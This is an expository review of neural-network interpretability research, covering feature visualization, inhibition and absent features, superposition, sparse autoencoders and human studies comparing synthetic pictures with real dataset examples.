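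The definition of error is also strict. It counts the single worst input among all possible grids of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. A viewer who was right about every photograph and wrong about one grid of noise would fail the test, even though that mistake wouldn't matter to an auditor. However, the counterexamples are such simple functions that it would be odd to assume training never produces anything like them. How often it does is an open question, and Geirhos and colleagues think answering it would require solving large problems in the theory of learning.

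They did indirectly test whether simpler functions are easier to read from a picture. If they are, people should find neurons that behave more linearly easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as the optimiser increased the activation further. Units with sharper changes in the first steps tended to have lower scores for human understanding (a rank correlation of −0.36). But a measure comparing the whole path with a straight line showed no relationship (0.02), and they treat the result as very preliminary.

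Their practical advice is to explore with pictures and confirm by other means. Sharkey and colleagues similarly regard such explanations as hypotheses. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, gives an example of such confirmation. Pictures of certain GoogLeNet neurons suggested that they detected curves. The researchers then drew artificial curves and found that the neurons responded over a wide range of radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. They also sorted dataset examples by activation, which revealed weak responses that a picture of the strongest input could not have shown. These came from things like edges and angles, which are reasonable near misses for a curve detector.

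### Moderate responses

A neuron can also respond to things that seem unrelated to its strongest input. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 channel that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A picture of its strongest input would probably show only the snow. Another channel responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different types of bird at different levels.

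They also measured how much the moderate responses matter. They set one channel at a time to zero, ran the network on ImageNet's validation photographs, and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each one. (The loss is the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training tries to reduce.) They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most:

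| Photographs counted, strongest first | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 100 photographs have seven or eight times their proportional share, so strong activations matter more, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the channel does. Even in the network's last block, where strong activations matter most, the top tenth accounts for only 39 per cent. However, the method adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few that change the network's answer.

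An experiment in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) also suggests that lower activations matter. It masked one range of activations at a time in the last feature layer, and masking the highest range changed the predictions about as much as masking lower ones. Yet according to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), most concept-based descriptions of neurons cover only the top 0.5 per cent of activations, and changing this cutoff changes the description.

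An easy remedy is to look at images from the whole range of activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) repeats Fong and Vedaldi's earlier advice to show a variety of activation quantiles so that extreme inputs don't dominate. This would have revealed the dogs in the skiing channel. It would be less useful for explaining why a neuron stays at zero, which can happen for more than one reason.

### Excitation and inhibition in the same image

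Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that slightly more than half the weights in typical ImageNet networks are negative. A pattern that feeds into a neuron through negative weights inhibits it. The optimiser keeps such patterns out of the picture because they would lower the neuron's activation, so we can't tell from the picture what they are.

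Hamblin and colleagues doubt that running the optimiser in reverse, to find the input with the lowest value, is informative. Totals of −1 and −50 both become zero, so the difference between them doesn't affect later layers or directly affect training. The inputs with the lowest values also often look meaningless. In GoogLeNet's first layer, the opposite of "orange above black" is "black above orange", but in later layers the images with the highest and lowest values seem unrelated.

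An experiment with 48 people tested this impression. Each participant saw six images that strongly activated an internal feature, then had to pick from nine others the images that would activate it most and least. Participants could pick out the strongest image in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at finding the weakest image in the first layer than in the other two.

Hamblin and colleagues propose studying **maximally tense images** instead, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time. Their example is a banana detector that has to ignore ducks' bills. Suppose that a yellow curved shape adds 2 to the neuron's total and a duck's face subtracts 2.5. A photograph of a duck then gives a total of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which becomes an activation of 0. A photograph of a blank wall also gives an activation of 0, but the negative weights make a difference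 only for the duck photograph, where the activation would be 2 without them.

To find such images, they estimate the contribution of each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer by multiplying hᵢ by the gradient of the neuron's total with respect to hᵢ. They add the positive contributions to get E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get E⁻. The duck has E⁺ = 2 and E⁻ = 2.5, while the wall has 0 for both. The method works only if the contributions add up to roughly the neuron's total. In tests on 20 class scores, the sum closely followed the true score when computed from most hidden layers, but not when computed from the pixels or in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations.

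In some tense images for one curve detector, one curve excited the neuron and another curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it. In others, both effects came from the same spot, where a heatmap can't separate them. The team therefore synthesised two pictures for each tense image, one from the positive contributions and one from the negative.

A tense image may reveal nothing about the neuron's purpose. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. An unrelated feature can therefore excite a neuron by accident, and negative weights may exist only to cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With twelve hidden neurons, each output depended only on its own input. With fewer, irrelevant inputs both excited and inhibited the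 outputs, although the correct output still had the highest value.

Something similar seems to happen in GoogLeNet. In its deeper layers, the same photographs tended to be tense for many different neurons, as we would expect if the tension came from general overlap. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that explaining inhibition cleanly in deep layers will probably require better ways of separating overlapping features.

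### Neurons driven by something absent

Inhibition can also carry useful information. To tell an Irish setter from a similar breed of spaniel, it helps to notice that the dog lacks a spaniel's snout. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron **encodes the absence** of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight from something that detects the concept and a source of positive input that activates the neuron when the concept is missing.

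In one experiment, a tiny network learned to separate images containing a green pixel from images without one. Every image also contained eight to twelve red, blue or purple pixels, whose number was unrelated to the class. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. The patches that activated this output most therefore showed red and blue pixels, which would mislead a viewer about the task. The green pixel appeared only in the patches that activated the output least.

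Ordinary attribution also misses the effect of absent features, because it divides credit among things that are in the image. An image without a green pixel has no green pixel to highlight. Hesse and colleagues suggest non-target attribution, which computes the attribution for a class on images of other classes. For the setter, one would measure what affects the "Irish setter" score in a photograph of a spaniel. If the network uses the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for a setter, the snout should receive a negative attribution.

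For networks trained on ImageNet, they used minimisation despite the doubts about it, but tested the results in images where inhibition could matter. They found the real image patches that activated each channel least and pasted these patches, 48 pixels square, into a random corner of the 100 photographs that activated the channel most. For comparison, they also pasted in random patches and the patches that activated the channel most. The table gives the average activations in the last layer before the classifier. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, for which they used the lowest value at any position instead of the average over positions.

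| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a most activating patch | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| With a least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Channels or neurons with a significant effect | 512 of 512 | 2,036 of 2,048 | 615 of 768 |

A random patch lowered the average in VGG19 by about 10 per cent, and a least activating patch lowered it by 68 per cent. The effect also appeared in earlier blocks of ResNet-50, but was weaker in the middle of the network. Pasting in concepts that an older method labels "NOT", as in "water but NOT blue", had almost the same effect as a random patch (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). In that method, "NOT" means only that the concept and the activation rarely occur in the same place, which doesn't show that the concept suppresses the activation.

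The counts in the last row are less dramatic than they look. The researchers chose each patch because it gave the channel a low value, so it would be surprising if most channels had shown no effect. The averages for the two convolutional networks also include negative values, which the network may later turn into zeros. A patch could therefore lower the average by adding negative values in its own corner, without weakening the response to the object elsewhere in the photograph.

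Hesse and colleagues also tested whether this changes ResNet-50's answers. For each photograph it had classified correctly, they found the most important channel in the last hidden layer and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's borders. The answer changed for 84 per cent of the photographs, against 8 per cent with random patches. But a patch showing another animal is also positive evidence for that animal. When the team prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress neurons, the answer changed for 8.2 per cent of the photographs with the least activating patches and 3.5 per cent with random ones. This second comparison is a better measure of inhibition. It shows a real but much smaller effect, though the test used only one channel per photograph.

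The channels the researchers examined more closely often combined evidence for one class with evidence against a similar one. One responded to border collies and was inhibited by Leonbergers, another dog breed. These examples are tidier than the full results because the researchers hand-picked three of eight patches for each channel. The full sets for two channels included several unrelated concepts.

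Absence can also be the wrong evidence, like the source tag on the horse photographs. In a well-known collection of skin images, harmless lesions often appear next to colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by putting a patch in every harmless training image and in none of the malignant ones. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless. It doesn't stop the network from treating a *missing* patch as evidence of cancer, so they added a second penalty, on the patch's non-target attribution for "malignant". The table shows the average accuracy over the two classes:

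| Training method | Patches as in training | No patches | Patches only on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for using presence | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for using presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

On images without patches, the network with the double penalty reached 81 per cent, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. The last column suggests that some bias remained, though Hesse and colleagues take the 81 per cent as a sign that the double penalty had removed it. When malignant lesions carried patches, this network recognised 43 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the network with only the standard correction, which had seemed largely free of the bias on images without patches.

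## Why a single neuron is often the wrong unit to explain

A channel that detects curves or border collies is convenient to study because it roughly matches one thing a person can name. But a network could represent a car along any direction in a layer's activation space, including one that combines many neurons.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single neurons have any special status. They took a set of held-out images and looked for those with the highest value of

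⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the representation of image x at some layer and the brackets measure how far it extends along a direction v. If v is a single neuron, this search finds its ordinary dataset examples. The team compared these with the top images for random v, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The images for random directions looked just as coherent. If that holds generally, a picture of a channel is no more meaningful than a picture of an arbitrary mixture of channels.

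They also cautioned that this kind of test doesn't explain behaviour on other inputs, which turned out to matter. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) scored AlexNet's channels over a whole dataset in which people had labelled regions such as cats and legs. They counted the concepts that matched at least one of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. When they applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a random mixture of all of them, the count fell by 80 per cent.

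The rotation loses no information, because later layers can undo it. When the team retrained those layers, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with a rotation and 51.9 per cent without. So the channels were better aligned with nameable concepts than random directions were. Some random mixtures, including one for heads, had very consistent top images, and their poorer match to concepts was visible only in the score over the whole dataset. This may explain why the 2013 comparison found no difference.

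A plausible reason for the alignment between features and neurons is that max(0, …) acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the neurons a **privileged basis** when something in the architecture singles them out like this. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to.

Individual neurons are usually easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, but a well-chosen mixture can be easier still. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automatic measure of interpretability and found directions across several neurons that scored better than individual neurons.

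### A neuron for cats and cars

A **polysemantic neuron** responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in module 4e of GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthesised pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so *Zoom In* concludes that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that detects dogs' heads facing left or right isn't polysemantic, because both cases belong to one idea.

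Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. These neurons make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

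GoogLeNet also hints at where these neurons come from. Module 4c has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Spreading features over shared neurons is called **superposition**. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixing probably saves neurons and doesn't just reflect a failure to tell the two apart.

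Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs are each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for the first input, the model predicts that word correctly but has to guess among three words for the other inputs. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. No choice of direction can separate its two meanings, because the neuron's output is the same for both.

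### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1) and a car as (0.7, 0.7).

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Cat and dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.42 |

The picture of neuron 1 shows a cat but not the car, because a cat activates the neuron more strongly. If the image had room for both, the activation would be 1.7, and the optimiser might produce a hybrid. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports something similar for a neuron late in a classifier, whose picture was often the same blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the optimisation started.

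Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), a car scores 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.99, more than the 0.71 that a cat or a dog scores alone. But a cat and a dog together score 1.42, so a picture made for the car's own direction could show a cat next to a dog.

Superposition is useful when features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, they could keep all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

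In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from the other two. If only one feature is active, an offset of −0.31 cancels the positive interference and max(0, …) removes the negative. Larger layers have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

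### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Researchers can group activations into directions by matrix factorisation, but the dominant tool has been the **sparse autoencoder**, a small network trained on the representations of a larger one. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns a representation x into a list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

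A decoder then rebuilds the representation from a dictionary of directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity rule, which penalizes every active feature. Each direction has length 1, because longer directions would allow smaller activations and make the penalty ineffective. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary that rewrites 512 neurons as 4,096 features.

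For the two-neuron layer, one encoder that works is

f_cat = max(0, a₁ − a₂)

f_dog = max(0, a₂ − a₁)

f_car = max(0, 2.5a₁ + 2.5a₂ − 2.5)

A car gives activations of 0, 0 and 1, and the decoder returns exactly (0.7, 0.7). 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a dog would give the same representation, also with no reconstruction error. The sparsity rule favors the car because its activations add up to 1.0, compared with 1.4 for the cat and dog. When a cat and a dog do appear together, this encoder wrongly gives a car activation of 2.5. Like superposition, the encoder relies on features rarely appearing together.

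Gorton (2024) applied the method to GoogLeNet in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The network's known curve-detecting neurons don't cover every orientation, and the autoencoder found curve features that filled several of the gaps. Gorton confirmed these features with artificial curves. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations into a feature for each, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the leftover feature shrank and the other two grew. This suggests the leftover feature was a flaw in the dictionary, but it also means a training setting partly determines which features appear.

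Most of the features do not closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examines a dictionary of features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and 82 per cent of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. In a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

### Pictures of features in a diffusion model

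If neurons are the wrong unit, making pictures of dictionary features should help. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) tried this on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. Because a feature can be active for different reasons at different denoising steps, they recorded how often each feature ranked among the 20 most active at each step. They then chose up to three peaks per feature and ran a separate optimisation at each one.

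The pictures of raw channels were mostly hard to interpret, such as one that mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Many dictionary features gave clearer pictures. One consistently produced strokes from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples shared that diagonal composition but no object or texture, so a viewer could easily have missed the pattern without the picture.

For another feature, optimisation produced clear human figures at two of its three peaks, but only plain images resembling the starting image at the third.

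| Denoising step | Picture | Activation reached |
|---|---|---|
| 621 | Human figure | 6.7 |
| 381 | Human figure | 3.4 |
| 121 | Plain image | 1.8 |

The feature might do something different at step 121, or the optimiser might have failed there, and the plain images don't show which. The highest activation also came at the peak where the feature was least often active, so the most vivid picture did not come from the most typical conditions.

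The method is partly circular, because the optimisation starts from an image generated with the same feature artificially amplified. Without that starting image, the pictures turned into noise. But amplifying the human-figure feature mostly gave uniform grey-blue images, so the figures probably didn't come from the starting image. The evidence is still limited to one layer of one model, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

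A slightly larger comparison by Zhou and colleagues, who developed EnergyDPS, supports the same conclusion. They generated sets of pictures for 100 random neurons and 100 random dictionary features of their vision model. An automatic evaluation gave the neurons an average interpretability score of 2.24 and a success rate of 28 per cent, and the features did substantially better. For the same reason, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured human understanding on autoencoder features instead of neurons.

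Explaining features instead of neurons doesn't remove the limits of showing a unit's strongest input. The pictures of the diagonal feature drove its activation to 10.6, while its maximum in normal operation was 3 to 4. A feature's activation is also a function of the input, like a neuron's, so the same theorems about what extremes can reveal apply to it.

### Features that the dictionary misses

A dictionary can reconstruct representations well without containing the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct dictionary size and target sparsity.

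When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

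A dictionary is likely to miss a cue that appears in only a small share of the training images, as a source tag might. An auditor looking for such a cue couldn't tell from a good reconstruction score that the dictionary had missed it.

The same team compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with versions whose parts were partly or wholly random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. One random version still leaves room for learning, because each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, enough for a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Even so, the comparison shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence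 that a dictionary is correct.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that dictionaries for language models with random weights also get high interpretability scores, possibly because the input data already contains overlapping features and multiplying by a weight matrix preserves them. If so, an interpretable feature may reflect the data rather than anything the network learned.

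### Different dictionaries from the same network

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a representation rather than a list of the features the model actually uses. TopK did best on the artificial data but was more sensitive to the starting weights than the older design.

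Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the representation and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and many responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same regions of the space from run to run, which suggests that the runs divided the same regions differently. These results are reassuring about the model's main behaviour, but less so about any rare feature an auditor might need.

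*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that linking the encoder and decoder more closely during training makes dictionaries much more similar across runs. But this agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since two runs could miss the same rare features.

### Other candidates for the unit

Researchers disagree about whether a dictionary direction is the right unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, a dictionary item or part of a circuit, and attributes these different uses to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

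A recent study supports using neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". With all other neurons set to their average values, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. This circuit is about as compact as the best one found with dictionary features. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output after another weight matrix had mixed the neurons together, and they needed circuits about 100 times larger. As with the rotated channels of AlexNet, the privileged basis made a large difference. The result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that matters for verbs may do something else in other text.

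Other proposals go beyond directions in the activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that making a representation vector longer without changing its direction can switch later neurons on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, object that directions, like linear probes, can separate two kinds of input without affecting the output. They use **centroids** instead of activations. To compute one, they take part of a network and add up the gradients of all its outputs with respect to its inputs. The result summarises how that part responds to a particular input. In a test with artificially coloured clothing images, centroids were less likely than activations to yield a colour feature that the network wasn't using. However, adding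 up gradients can hide the effect of a change that raises one output by as much as it lowers another, because the two cancel.

A third proposal comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which finds that some of the units that influence behaviour are products of a "filler" vector and a "role" vector. In "the dog chased the cat", the fillers would be "dog" and "cat", and the roles subject and object. With 1,000 fillers and 10 roles, this account needs only 1,010 vectors, whereas a dictionary that gave each pairing its own direction would need 10,000 entries and would not show that "dog" as subject and "dog" as object involve the same animal.

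## Whether people understand neurons better from synthetic pictures or real examples

Whether the chosen unit is a neuron, a channel or a dictionary feature, a researcher still has to show people what it responds to, usually with synthesised pictures or dataset examples. The argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization* suggests that synthesised pictures should be more informative. Researchers first tested this for units inside a network in 2020, eleven years after Erhan and colleagues introduced the method. They found that real photographs, which they had included only as a baseline, were more informative than the synthesised pictures.

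### Retrieving dataset examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found dataset examples using GoogLeNet and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 by 224. For each channel, they ranked the photographs by average activation over all positions. They used the values before the max(0, …) step, so photographs with negative values could still be ranked.

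Ranking photographs by their average value favours patterns that fill the frame. In module 4d, which has 196 positions, a photograph with a value of 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else averages about 0.05, while one with a value of 0.5 at every position averages 0.5. Ranking by the highest value at any position would reverse their order. Cropping can also matter because it removes 16 pixels from each side, which might include part of a source tag in the corner.

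### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial of the 2020 experiments, a participant saw two test photographs, one from near the top of a channel's list and one from near the bottom, and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. Reference images at the sides of the screen, either photographs or synthetic pictures made with the 2017 recipe, illustrated the channel. In the standard version, nine of the reference images activated the channel strongly and nine weakly.

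The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all of whom knew convolutional networks. The second covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom did not know convolutional networks. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, each of whom saw only one kind of reference. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time, and the margins are two standard errors.

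| Experiment | Synthetic references | Real references |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, nine strong and nine weak references | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| 23 participants, nine strong and nine weak references | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| 23 participants, one strong reference | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| 260 online participants | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

The first group was close to chance without any references, so the synthetic pictures helped. But photographs helped more, and also made people faster and more confident. In the first experiment, correct answers took about 3.7 seconds less with photographs.

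Experts did no better than other people in the second experiment. It also made little difference in this task whether the researchers chose channels at random or picked ones with especially clear pictures. Published neuron pictures may well still be a flattering selection, as critics had suspected.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to bring out people's best performance, using test photographs from opposite ends of the list. When they looked through the results channel by channel, they were often surprised that participants could find the right answer.

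Photographs could have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images, which seems fair. However, someone can match photographs without knowing what in them matters. A participant who sees nine photographs of dogs on grass can pick out the tenth without deciding whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. The main argument for synthesising pictures was that they could separate the two.

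### Covering part of a photograph

The 2021 paper tested that argument more directly. Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16 per cent of the image. They placed one square where it left the channel's activation lowest and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the channel responded to dogs' heads, for example, they should choose the copy in which the head was still visible.

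The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. One group saw no references and got 60 ± 3 per cent right. The group that saw synthetic pictures got 68 ± 4 per cent right. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and each averaged 66 or 67 per cent.

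Synthetic pictures helped, but hardly more than the alternatives. Simple rules that ignore the network did nearly as well. Choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object was right 63 per cent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.

Photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic pictures in this task, which suggests that some of their earlier advantage came from matching whole scenes. The task may also be too hard to reveal differences between the methods. Even the two lead authors, who had designed it, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. The gap in activation between the two copies varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was large. A square of fixed size also can't cover every pattern neatly.

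Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) used a matching task with five sets of natural images to find an upper limit on what people can learn from synthetic pictures. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

### Nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, because GoogLeNet could be a special case. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They chose 84 units at random from each network and kept the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks.

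With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Larger networks were no easier to understand, and the newest designs were slightly harder than GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made no practical difference.

Photographs were more useful than synthetic pictures in every network for which the team tested both. Weak activation does not explain the result, because the program made each unit's synthetic pictures as diverse as it could while still activating the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph did. Synthetic pictures from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were clearly more useful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less useful than photographs.

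With photographs, people who felt sure of an answer were more often right for almost all the networks, but with synthetic pictures this was true for two networks at most.

The team made no synthetic pictures for vision transformers because the available method seemed to work mainly by adding a lot of noise, which amounts to a random search. The direct comparisons by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues all used versions of the 2017 recipe, so newer methods such as MACO or EnergyDPS might narrow the gap.

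### Right answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* raises a more basic problem with the two-photograph task, which is that people can solve it by elimination. Suppose the weakly activating references make it obvious that a unit does not detect corn. If one test photograph shows corn, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit does detect.

To measure how much this helps, the team reran the task for two of the nine networks. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants who relied on them alone should have scored 50 per cent.

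| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control experiment | 62 | 46 |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the 2023 experiment | 83% | 80% |

Both groups beat chance. Measured against the new baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50 for interpretability, because it scores about 26 points above its baseline (the paper gives 27) and ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its own. This reverses the 2023 ranking, in which ResNet-50 led by 83 per cent to 80.

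The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. Suppose people recognise a unit's pattern in a share k of the trials and fall back on elimination in the rest, where they succeed at the baseline rate b. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives

k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50, k is 23/40, or 57.5 per cent. For ViT-B/32, it is 26.4/46.4, or 56.9 per cent, so the two are practically tied. With either correction, ResNet-50's original three-point lead is not evidence that it is easier to understand.

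Elimination may also have favoured photographs over synthetic pictures. A photograph of corn rules out corn quite clearly, whereas a picture synthesised to give the lowest activation often looks meaningless. But this can't account for the whole difference, because in the 2020 experiments photographs also did better when participants saw only strongly activating references and so had no weak examples to eliminate with.

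### Pointing to a feature and describing it

The same team designed two tasks in which participants cannot answer by ruling out a wrong photograph. In the first, participants study an explanation of an internal feature and then click where they think the feature is active in a new photograph. In the second, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's final representation. The team took 559 photographs and chose the three features that mattered most for each network's prediction on each photograph. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature was active. Because they saw all of these together, we can't tell from the study which helped most.

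To score a click, the program uses a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) if p is at least m, and 0.5p/m otherwise.

For example, if 70 per cent of the pixels are below the average and the clicked pixel is above 85 per cent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that the clicked pixel has the average value. The team describes this score as chance, but random clicks in this example would average only 0.40, because most of the pixels are below the average.

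The team scored descriptions in two ways. **Plausibility** is the CLIP similarity between the description and small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature is most active. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Using crops favors more precise descriptions. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on whole photographs, but the more specific description scored higher on the crops. **Agreement** is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

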